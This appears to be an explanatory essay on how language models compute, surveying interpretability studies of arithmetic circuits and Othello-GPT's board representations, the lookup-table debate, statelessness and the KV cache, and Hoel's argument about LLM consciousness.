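*The Clock and the Pizza* finds that networks switch sharply between the two methods as their width and attention strength vary. Many networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel.

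*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks, though they differ in detail, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This theorem says that we can work out a number from its remainders after division by suitable smaller numbers. For instance, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Groups of neurons in these networks narrow down the answer in a similar way. Each group favours numbers at roughly regular intervals, and only the right answer fits all the groups.

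### Circles in full-size models

Findings from a network trained only on sums modulo 113 may not apply to models trained on ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for circles in three such models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using sums of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of these right, compared with 23% of the additions in Nikankin and colleagues' test, which used numbers up to 300 and prompts without instructions.

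Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 17 is in the same place as 7 and 27, so this circle gives the last digit.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state with the one it has for the right number. This raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Inserting only the part described by the helix formula, which uses nine numbers, raised it by 7.21. A formula that used nine powers of the number instead of circles raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore contains most of what the model needs for addition. It explains less about some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

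Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into logits. They conclude that the model uses the Clock, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they say the Clock could be just one of several methods the model uses. The Pizza would also begin with circles for the two numbers and end with a circle for their sum, so finding helices for the numbers and the sum doesn't show which method the model uses.

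Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, narrowed the search for the neurons that do addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. They asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, using circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and then converts 14 to February. It does not count around a circle of 12, even though it represents the months in a circle. The 28 neurons form separate groups, each computing the sum on one circle.

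*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain account of the same work by Goodfire, the interpretability company involved, works through 8 + 6 on each circle. The remainders after division by 2 are 0 and 0, which add to 0. After division by 5, they are 3 and 1, which add to 4. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 8 and 6 make 14, which is in the same position as 4. Together these results point to a number that ends in 4. When the researchers moved the model's state to a different sum on all the circles at once, the month it named changed accordingly. However, they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and Goodfire calls its explanation "compelling, but incomplete".

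### One mechanism or two?

The heuristics and the circles may be two descriptions of the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons rises and falls at regular intervals as the numbers in the sum change. A neuron whose activity repeats every 10 numbers is most active for sums with a particular last digit. If we listed the prompts that activate it most, as Nikankin and colleagues do, we would give it a label such as "result ends in 8". We would label a neuron that repeats every 2 numbers "result is even", and one that repeats every 100 could look like it responds to a range of results.

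This would also explain how a neuron can respond to a property of the answer before the model has produced the answer. The model has to combine the two numbers in "226 - 68 =" to determine that the result ends in 8. If a neuron responds to results ending in 8, either the circuit has already combined the numbers, at least in part, or the neuron helps combine them. The neuron's label describes when it is active but not this computation. A set of these labels can therefore look like unrelated rules even if one systematic calculation produced all the patterns they describe.

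Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use these waves but consider them only part of the mechanism. Some evidence supports this view. One of their subtraction neurons responds to results divisible by 8, a pattern that doesn't correspond to any of the four circles. Their neurons also miss some prompts they should match, whereas a clean wave would be regular. Their study covers all four arithmetic operations, while the case for the Clock rests on addition.

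For addition, the two studies probably describe much the same mechanism, the first one neuron at a time and the second as a whole. One could test this by changing the model's state along one circle and checking whether every neuron with a related label responds as the wave predicts. There is much less evidence that a single algorithm underlies multiplication and division.

### Adding without a carry

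Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku also divides addition between parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, and another finds its last digit.

Suppose the model has to add 36 and 59, and the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. The second path uses only the 6 and the 9, which give a last digit of 5. The only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. The model doesn't have to carry a 1, because the estimate from the first path already includes it.

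The path for the last digit could easily be a table, because there are only 100 pairs of digits. The same 100 rows would work for sums of any length, much as the adder uses its eight rows for every column. The estimate is harder to extend. To leave only one candidate with the right last digit, it has to narrow the sum down to ten consecutive numbers. That is fairly easy with two-digit numbers, but with ten-digit numbers the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in two billion. A model would therefore need more paths for the digits in between.

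Long sums are also difficult because models write from left to right. Changing 4,444 + 5,555 to 4,444 + 5,556 changes every digit of the answer, from 9,999 to 10,000, so the model has to compute the carry before it writes the first digit. Writing out the sum column by column from the right, as children do, avoids this problem because each carry becomes part of the text.

The studies of neurons and circles use only numbers that fit in one token. Some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, split every number into single digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that these models must use additional algorithms to put the digits together. Nikankin and colleagues say that their conclusions might not apply to such models.

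### Is a bag of heuristics a table?

The mechanism that Nikankin and colleagues describe resembles a table in that each neuron stores a fixed pattern together with a set of answers, which is why they call the neurons "memorized heuristics". But the answer to a sum comes from the overlap between patterns. For example, thirty neurons, one for each value of the ones, tens and hundreds digits, would be enough to pick out any number from 0 to 999, even though each neuron alone fits 100 numbers equally well.

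The neurons don't depend much on the wording of the question, unlike the entries in Block's table. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as stories. They found a common set of neurons that the models need for all three formats.

Sharing neurons doesn't guarantee the same answer, though. These are the shares of multiplications that each model got right, out of 2,520:

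| | Symbols | Code | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

Unlike a pocket calculator, Llama-3-8B can solve an arithmetic problem in one form and fail when the same problem is phrased differently. Naganna and colleagues think that the models have the right neurons but don't always activate them properly. They copied the shared neurons' activity from Llama-3-8B's successful attempts into its failed attempts at the same problems. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. But the model may already have worked out the answer by these layers, so the experimenters may have been partly copying the answer itself. The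 result shows that the shared neurons can deliver an answer in any of the three forms, but it is weaker evidence about why the model failed.

Nikankin and colleagues didn't check which of their sums were in the training text, so their results don't show how well the large models do on sums they have never seen. Their case against memorisation rests on what the neurons do. The network trained on sums modulo 113 provides more direct evidence, but for a much simpler task.

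Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama3-8B and found that the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average. These errors therefore differ from those of a table, which fails when it has no entry for a question. The neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker for the sums the model got wrong, and didn't favour the right number strongly enough.

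## Othello moves and colour names: inputs with no stored answer

Yetman bases his case against the table view on inputs that were absent from a model's training data. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, but a person who can multiply can work it out. He quotes Gallistel and King, who write that tables "only give back what has been already put in". So if a transformer does well on inputs that weren't in its training data, it can't be fetching stored answers to them.

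Yetman argues only that language models don't always work by table lookup, and accepts that they sometimes do. His evidence comes from the board game Othello and from colour names.

### Othello without a quarter of its games

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their colour on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, Black may play on the empty square in a row that reads empty, white, white, black. That row would not make the move legal if an earlier move had turned the last disc white.

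In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5, and the model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

Othello has far too many possible games for a model to memorise, so most of the test games were new to it. To make sure, Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%. Even if a quarter of the test games began with C5 and all the additional errors occurred in them, the error rate in those games would be only about 0.05%.

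Yetman says that this model had never seen a large number of the possible board configurations. Li and colleagues are more careful, noting in a footnote that different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so some of the test positions may also have come up in training. The model had never seen the test sequences themselves, which rules out a table indexed by the whole sequence, as Block's is indexed by the whole conversation. It could still be a system that works out the board first and then looks it up.

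The error rate is also a lenient measure because it counts only the model's top prediction. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT assigns to all illegal moves. This total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58, so a program that sampled its moves from these probabilities would make an illegal move about one time in 14 at that point.

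### Is there a board inside the model?

Yetman thinks good answers alone don't show how a system produces them. He imagines a driver, Maha, who has to pick up the children from school on her way home but has never driven there from where she is. If she arrives home with the children, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or followed a rule, such as "take every right turn", that happens to work in her town.

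Li and colleagues studied Othello-GPT with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's internal activity. Their best probe got the state of a square wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. However, these probes were two-layer networks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a probe may itself be computing the board. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, got more than 20% of squares wrong.

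Changing the labels solved this problem. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Neel Nanda and others trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. These probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of layer 4 onward.

The exclusive-or networks help explain why the labels matter so much. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and White is about to move. Its colour therefore depends on whether two facts, that the disc is "mine" and that Black is about to move, are both true or both false. This is the reverse of exclusive-or, and no weighted sum of the two facts can compute it. A linear probe for black and white would therefore do badly even if the model represented the whole board perfectly as "mine"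 and "yours".

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this board. They altered its activity until the probe's output showed one square changed, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions scored against the same legal moves. For 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

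I think the impossible boards are better evidence against the table view than the missing opening is. No sequence of legal moves leads to these boards, so no set of legal games could have provided an entry for them.

### Colours and compass points

Yetman's second case involves GPT-3, which is a language model in the ordinary sense, unlike Othello-GPT with its vocabulary of only 60 tokens. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 prompts that paired the names of 63 colours with their RGB codes, which measure a colour's red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. Six were the primary and secondary colours, and the other 57 came from one part of the spectrum, such as shades of red. GPT-3 then had to name colours from another part, such as navy blue.

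Many web pages list RGB codes, so GPT-3 could have memorised the answers. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the colour space, so that every name got a new code but the relations between colours stayed the same. A quarter turn of the colour cube around its blue axis, for example, gives red the code that normally belongs to yellow, and yellow the code for green. As a further control, they assigned the names to codes at random.

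They ran similar tests with directions. In these, the prompt contained small grids of zeros with a single 1, whose position stood for a direction. After examples of north, east and northeast, the model had to name directions such as south and west. These are the shares of questions for which one of GPT-3's three most probable answers was right:

| | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
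| Colours | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Spatial terms, such as "left" and "top" | 64% | 65% | 21% |

GPT-3 did no worse after the rotation. Relying on memorised codes should have made it do worse, so it must have used the examples in the prompt.

But the colour result is weaker than it looks. An answer had to match only part of the name, so "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". Yetman mistakenly says that answers had to match exactly, which would make the 34% an underestimate. Since the prompt always contained the basic colours, GPT-3 could have scored well by naming the basic colour with the closest code. That method would work equally well after a rotation and would fail with random codes, which is the pattern in the table. The kernel smoother that estimates house prices could do the same with no prior information about colours. However, Patel and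 Pavlick report the same trends, with lower scores, when they required an exact match.

The compass test avoids this problem because the word "south" isn't in the prompt, so no blend of the examples could produce it. GPT-3 has to combine the examples with something it learned from ordinary text, such as the fact that south is the opposite of north. If it were only naming a direction missing from the prompt, it would have done just as well with the random assignment, where it scored only 9%.

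Only the largest model could do any of this. The next largest, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, scored 19%, 18% and 16% on the three versions of the colour test.

### A table that can translate "kitty"

Both experiments are evidence against the view that language models are lookup tables requiring an exact match, but few of the models' critics have such a table in mind. Yetman discusses Subbarao Kambhampati, who describes the models as doing approximate retrieval, and Walid Saba, who compares them to fuzzy hash tables. A fuzzy hash table groups similar inputs and gives them similar outputs, so it can respond to inputs that nobody entered. Softmax similarly blends the values of partly matching keys.

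Yetman's example is an English–French translator with two entries, "cat" (*chat*) and "kitten" (*chaton*). It stores each word as a set of neighbouring letter pairs, so "kitten" becomes ki, it, tt, te and en. It gives a new word the translation of the entry that shares the most pairs with it. "Kitty" (ki, it, tt, ty) shares three pairs with "kitten" and none with "cat". The translator therefore returns *chaton*, which is about right.

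Yetman stops there, but it is worth trying the same translator on a few other words:

| New word | Pairs shared with "cat" | Pairs shared with "kitten" | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitty | 0 | 3 | *chaton* | Yes |
| tomcat | 2 | 0 | *chat* | Roughly |
| kitchen | 0 | 3 | *chaton* | No |
| mitten | 0 | 4 | *chaton* | No |
| feline | 0 | 0 | None | No |

The translator generalises only as well as spelling predicts meaning. It matches "kitten" more closely to "mitten" than to "kitty". It could translate "feline" correctly only if it grouped words by meaning, as the attention head did when it matched "January bird" to "April fish".

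Yetman replies that the groups are themselves learned representations of features of the input, so approximate retrieval is a version of his own view rather than an alternative to it. His definition of representation is fairly demanding. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The letter pairs plausibly meet this definition, although they represent spelling rather than cats.

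This is a good reply to the claim that models have no representations because they only retrieve, but it does little to show that they do more than retrieve. Kambhampati could accept that the groups are representations and still maintain that the model matches its input to stored items and returns what it finds. The translator's two entries may count as representations too, but having them doesn't make it any cleverer.

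The definition may even include Block's machine. The machine's place in its tree of conversations carries information about whether the interrogator has mentioned his mother, and its replies depend on that place and are appropriate to it. Yetman could object that no single state represents the mother having been mentioned. She is mentioned on many separate branches, and changing the reply on one of them affects only the conversations that reach it. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, researchers can edit the model's representation of a square by moving its activity along a single fixed direction, and the predicted moves change accordingly, as *Agentic Large Language Models* describes.

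So Yetman's reply partly just gives the lookup table a new name, but the Othello experiments supply what the reply lacks. A fuzzy table of move sequences would do badly at Othello, because two games that differ in one early move can have different legal moves much later. Similar boards are a better guide to legal moves than similar sequences, but to use them the model has to work out the board before it can look anything up. As with attention heads, the dispute is then about how the model computes the address.

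### A thousand patterns on the board

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines games of this kind by a starting board, an update rule that gives the board after each move, and a validation rule that gives the legal moves on any board. Othello-GPT needs some version of both rules, and it may have learned each as a large collection of local rules.

This is the best guess of Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. In one of their examples of how the model updates the board, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This rule of thumb is wrong when B4 or C4 is in fact "mine", and later layers then correct the mistake.

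For the validation rule, Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. They found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early in a game.

Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a short decision tree to predict each neuron's activity from the board. Each tree is a series of questions, such as whether E2 is "mine". The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in layer 5. When the researchers replaced such neurons with the trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately.

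They also switched off the neurons for one pattern and checked whether the model still predicted the move that the pattern makes legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore help the model predict the moves their labels suggest, but in most cases the move kept at least 1% of its original probability, so the model must have other ways to find it.

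A defender of the lookup view could reasonably describe the last step as a lookup in a table of about a thousand patterns. But these entries cover every position in every game, and their keys are parts of a board that the earlier layers had to reconstruct from a list of moves. As with the arithmetic neurons, an apparent bag of rules may also be an algorithm. A reader of the post by Lin and colleagues points out that even an ordinary program for finding legal moves runs many local checks in sequence, and that these would look like unrelated rules if they all ran at once, as they would within a transformer layer. Lin and colleagues can't rule out that the model has also learned a single compact algorithm.

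### The same board after different openings

Later studies disagree about how coherently such models represent the game. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and developed very similar features, which they consider much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the original experiments. But a player who knows which squares are neighbours must also keep track of the discs' changing colours.

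A stricter test is whether a model treats a board the same way regardless of the moves that led to it. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa and colleagues applied this test to two versions of Othello-GPT. The version that Li and colleagues trained on random games passed, but the version trained on games between expert players failed. It predicted a move after one opening but did not predict it after another opening that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

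The two versions have the same architecture, so the difference must come from their training. The expert version learned from only about 112,000 games, and strong players avoid most legal moves, so it could often predict the next move by learning which moves tend to follow which. In Li and colleagues' original tests, its top prediction was legal about 95% of the time, and their best probe misread 9.4% of squares, far fewer than on an untrained network. A model can evidently contain a rough representation of the board and usually make legal moves, yet still depend on familiar sequences.

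### How philosophers judge language models

Yetman cites several critics whose statements sound like the table view. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote that to respond coherently to new inputs, a language model "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". No finite system can do that, so their claim seems to imply that language models will fail on new inputs, but the models have since become much better at responding to them.

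A year later, Bender and others described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Yetman points out that this can be read in two ways. If it only describes the task of combining words according to how they occur in text, it is true but doesn't explain how the models do it. If it means that the models draw their output from a learned table, the experiments count against it. Bender and her co-authors were mainly arguing that language models don't understand language or learn meaning, which someone could accept without believing that the models are tables.

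Block has criticised language models, but not for being conversational tables. His *Assignment 6*, an undated handout for a philosophy class, asks students to assess five claims he had made about the models: that they have no model of the world and no explicit memory, no variable binding (attaching a particular value to a general placeholder), no recursion, no hierarchical representations of language, and no goals. The handout doesn't give his reasons. These claims are about missing kinds of processing, which fits his view that the conversational table lacks richness. Othello-GPT shows that a transformer can learn a model of a very small world, but it doesn't address his other claims.

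Yetman notes that the philosopher Alex Grzankowski has also discussed lookup tables in connection with language models. He counts Grzankowski's work as part of an emerging consensus that representations are valuable for explaining what these models do.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part I*, Millière and Buckner (2024) qualify their claim that language models are more than Blockheads. They note that neural networks can memorise millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no principle to learn, and that language models can reproduce long passages of their training text. They compare a model that passes an exam whose questions were in its training data to a student who found the answer key online. But they think the models can also blend patterns from their training data flexibly enough to produce something new.

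Millière and Buckner don't see that description as a concession, though a supporter of approximate retrieval might accept it as one. They point out that many empiricist philosophers, including David Hume, thought that flexible enough copying of abstract patterns from past experience could be the basis of intelligence, and even of creativity and rational decisions. On the empiricists' view, the fact that a model recombines what it has stored isn't a reason to deny that it is intelligent.

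## A chat model that rereads the whole conversation at every turn

Block's table and a chat model are also alike in taking the whole conversation so far as input, regardless of how each works inside. A chat model therefore has to go back to the first word each time it answers.

### Two turns of a conversation

Suppose a user writes that her sister Ana has just moved to Oslo and asks what to give her. The model suggests a scarf. The user then asks, "Would she wear it in July?" To get the second reply, the chat program sends the system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the service), the first question and the model's suggestion to the model again, along with the new question. The model can work out that "she" is Ana and "it" is the scarf because both are mentioned in the text it has just received. Its weights have not changed since before the conversation began.

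Engineers call such a model stateless. The University of Cambridge's teaching page *Keeping track of information* warns programmers that every call to a model is independent, so their own program has to carry the conversation from one call to the next. Resending the conversation is wasteful because, as Ronacher (2025) points out, the total text sent grows with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 200 tokens, the tenth request contains about 2,000 tokens, but the ten requests together contain about 11,000.

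The text on the user's screen may be only part of the input. Ronacher notes that some companies hide the model's reasoning and return it as an encrypted block, which the user's program has to send back with the next question. Zechner (2025) replies that the conversation is still "fully replayable" from the user's side. So if we say that the reply depends on the transcript, the transcript has to include this hidden text.

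With that correction, the reply depends only on the transcript, the fixed weights and the random numbers the program uses to pick tokens. Block's machine also picks its replies at random.

### A table for every chat model

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel draws the comparison most directly. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026), he contrasts people, who learn from a conversation as it goes along, with language models, which receive the entire history as part of each new input. His blog post *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, adds that "a lookup table can do just the same". (When Millière and Buckner compare language models to Block's machine, they are concerned with retrieval from memory rather than with this shared form of input.)

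A model accepts a limited number of tokens, so it can receive only finitely many transcripts. For each one, the weights fix the probability of every possible next token. Someone could in principle write all these probabilities in a table, with one row for each transcript. A program that looked up the right row, picked a token using those probabilities, added it to the transcript and looked up the next row would produce every reply with the same probability as the model, though perhaps at a different speed.

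This is also true of a pocket calculator. Its display depends on which keys you have pressed since you switched it on, so a list pairing every key sequence with its display would describe its behaviour completely, even though the calculator adds numbers rather than looking up the answers in such a list.

In general, suppose that a deterministic system has a state s, which changes with each input x, and that its output y depends on its state:

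new s = g(old s, x)

y = h(new s)

After two inputs, the output is h(g(g(s₀, x₁), x₂)), where s₀ is the starting state. After any number of inputs, the output is still a function of s₀ and the inputs so far. If the system also uses random numbers, we can count them among the inputs. A person whose brain followed such rules would also fit this description. An equivalent table therefore lists the system's outputs, but we can't infer from its existence how the system produces them.

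A chat model is unusual in that it receives the whole conversation again at every turn. A calculator receives one key press at a time and keeps the effect of earlier presses in its internal state. But this difference has little to do with intelligence. Someone who forgot everything every few minutes and reread a complete diary before each reply would be slow, but they could still reason about what they had read.

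### What the key-value cache keeps

In practice, a chat system avoids much of the rereading by keeping a key-value cache. Processing each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens in every layer, so the system stores these vectors instead of recomputing them.

It can do this because the mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. In the first layer, the key and value for "Ana" depend only on that token and its position. The attention output at that position, and everything computed there in later layers, depends only on "Ana" and the tokens before it. Adding "Would she wear it in July?" to the end of the transcript therefore changes none of these vectors.

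To write 100 tokens after a transcript of 1,000, a model without a cache has to process 104,950 token positions, because it starts again for every new token, while a model with a cache has to process only 1,099. But the cache uses a lot of memory. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, estimate 136 kilobytes per token for a model with 4 billion parameters. Many systems discard the cache at the end of a reply and process the history again at the next turn. Yu, Lin and Li (2023), in *Stateful Large Language Model Serving with Pensieve*, designed their system to avoid this repeated processing.

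Mathematically, using the cache and recomputing its contents give the same result. But computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Cached and uncached runs often add numbers in different orders, so their results can differ.

Studies disagree about how often this changes the text. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with and without a cache in six models and got identical output every time. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, generated up to 128 tokens with three models in 16-bit arithmetic. The texts with and without a cache always diverged at some point, even when the model always took the most probable token. In 32-bit arithmetic, no token changed. Length may explain part of the disagreement, because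 a longer text gives the model more chances to reach a near tie between two tokens, where a tiny error can decide which one it picks.

Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, had a 14-billion-parameter model continue 200 partly written answers to science questions. With 16-bit numbers, 166 continuations changed when the program rebuilt the cache in a single pass instead of keeping the original, though the share of correct answers changed by only one percentage point. With 32-bit numbers, none changed. In a check on 12 questions, rebuilding the cache one token at a time, as the model had originally built it, reproduced every number exactly. The tokens and weights therefore determine everything in the cache except rounding differences that depend on the order in which the computer added numbers.

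### Is a state that can be rebuilt a real state?

*Position* (2025) argues that language models aren't normal agents and says that they lack state transitions in the classical sense when they run. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a transformer as a recurrent network, which updates an internal state with each input, except that the transformer's state can grow without limit.

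Oren and colleagues' description seems better while the model is writing a reply. Lorup took pairs of runs that had read the same tokens but then wrote different continuations, and swapped their caches. In all 67 pairs, each run then wrote the continuation that belonged to the cache it received, so the cache was clearly acting as a state. Between requests, it makes sense to call the model stateless, because the program can throw the cache away and lose only time.

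A state can matter even if it can be rebuilt. A chess player can reconstruct a position from a list of moves, but still has to look at the position to choose a good move. Othello-GPT similarly works out the board from the moves. A chat model computes intermediate states of this kind whether it reads the transcript once or twenty times.

Block's table has nothing comparable to rebuild, since the only thing between input and output is the machine's place in the list. When researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model answered a prompt about Dallas with Sacramento. The same change can't be made to Block's table, because it has no representation of Texas, only a separate reply for each conversation in which Dallas comes up.

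Rereading limits what a model can keep hidden. In *The Stateless AI Guessing Game*, Mayne wanted a model to choose an object for the user to guess, but found that it didn't keep the same choice from turn to turn. He solved this by having the model write the object into the transcript in a disguised form, such as a numerical code or a foreign language.

The architecture doesn't quite rule out a silent choice. If the vectors at the point where the model said it was ready already favoured "teapot", they would favour it again on every rereading, and later tokens could attend to them. But the earlier text would have determined that choice, so the same text would lead to the same choice every time, apart from rounding, whereas a person who heard the same words on two days could think of a teapot on the first and a bicycle on the second.

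### Models that write to memory during use

Some models do carry a state in place of the text. Recurrent layers such as Mamba's store a fixed-size summary, so they need no growing cache, but they can't keep every detail of a long text.

Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, give a model a much larger memory to write to. Each memory layer has 262,144 slots and finds the eight that best match a query using product keys, the method of combining half-keys described earlier. The model normally reads 512 tokens at a time. After each block, it adjusts the slots it used to bring the value retrieved at each token closer to a vector for the next token. When a similar query comes up later, the memory can supply what followed last time, rather like an induction head. A gate determines how much of the retrieved value to use.

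Zhao and Jones hid codes in long texts and asked models for one of them. Models without full attention often found fewer than 10% of the codes after one reading, but more than 50% after a second and more than 70% after further readings. The memory also worked on texts of 128,000 tokens, although training used only 4,000 at a time. Models with full attention in some or all layers learned to make little use of the new memory, presumably because the cache already held what they needed.

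The memory was also bad at keeping what it had learned. The researchers gave models text from six fields in turn, including mathematics, law and medicine. The models became better at predicting text from each field while processing it, but the improvement often disappeared when they moved on to the next.

A model that can write to memory doesn't necessarily carry anything from one conversation to another. *LSTMem* (2026) updates its memory token by token, but empties it before each independent history in its tests. It also keeps the history in the prompt, so the answer still depends only on the history and the question.

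Chat products that retain information about a user from one week to the next usually store it outside the model and insert some of it into the prompt. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes this outside material, kept in logs, profiles and documents, from what is in the weights and what is in the current prompt. If a chatbot's reply next month mentions that Ana lives in Oslo, it may be because the program saved a note with that fact and sent it along with the new question. Saving the note doesn't change the model, which is still a fixed function of the text it receives.

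### Hoel's argument about consciousness

Hoel uses the table to argue that today's language models aren't conscious, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be one. His paper appeared in December 2025, was revised in January 2026, and builds on earlier work with Johannes Kleiner. It begins by describing how to test a theory of consciousness. An experimenter uses the theory to predict what a system experiences from its internal workings, and independently infers what it experiences from its behaviour, such as a report of seeing red. If the prediction and the inference disagree in every case, the theory is false.

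The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. For any language model with fixed weights, there is a lookup table that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Whatever we infer from the model's behaviour, we must also infer from the table's.
2. Suppose a theory calls the model conscious because of something the table lacks, such as many layers. It then predicts that the table isn't conscious, although the table's behaviour supports the opposite inference just as well as the model's does. The theory is therefore false.
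3. Suppose instead that the theory calls both of them conscious. The table has no interesting internal workings, so the theory can only be relying on inputs and outputs. But the experimenter's inference relies on these too, so prediction and inference can never disagree. Hoel calls such a theory trivial, because no experiment could count against it.
4. So no theory that is both falsifiable and non-trivial can call the model conscious. If the true theory of consciousness has both properties, the model isn't conscious.

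Hoel also puts a third system between the model and the table, a network with a single, extremely wide hidden layer. By a known theorem, such a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. We can also turn a table into such a network by giving each possible input its own hidden neuron, much as in our four-cell exclusive-or network. Hoel uses the wide network to argue that little separates a language model from a table. It already has neurons, weights and matrix multiplications, so a theory can't use any of these to distinguish the model from the table.

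Block used his table to make a point about intelligence, and Hoel's conclusion doesn't apply to intelligence. Hoel says language models are intelligent, at least in the everyday sense, while a human baby isn't. One could accept Hoel's proof and still think a chat model reasons.

The second step would conflict with Block's view if we applied it to intelligence. By Hoel's standard, a theory that denied the table intelligence would fail, because the table's conversation is as good as anyone's. Block concludes instead that sensible conversation is poor evidence of intelligence once we know that it came from a table. A defender of conscious language models could likewise say that a report of pain counts for less when we know that it came from a table. Hoel considers a related limit on the evidence, testing theories only on humans, but objects that the behaviour of language models would then be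 no evidence of consciousness at all. Discounting the table's reports, however, doesn't require us to discount everything a machine says.

### Objections from size and from philosophy

julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, objects that nobody could ever build the table. For Pythia-12B, a fairly small model, it would take about 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes, so there can be no observations of how it behaves. If we meet something that talks like a language model, we can be sure that it isn't a table.

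In a comment below the post, apparently Hoel himself replies that a machine we can define but not build can still refute a theory. If such a machine would refute general relativity, we wouldn't rescue the theory by pointing out that the machine was too expensive. The logic seems right, and Block made a similar reply about his own table. But Hoel also says in his paper that the argument is especially strong against language models because their substitutes are "constructible", while a human's might not be. If it's enough that we can define a substitute, that reason for treating people differently becomes weaker.

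The comment also mentions the shortest program that computes the same function as the model. This version avoids the problem of size, since that program can't be longer than one that runs the model itself. But it is much less obvious that the shortest program isn't conscious, because nobody knows what it looks like and it might contain a lot of the model's structure.

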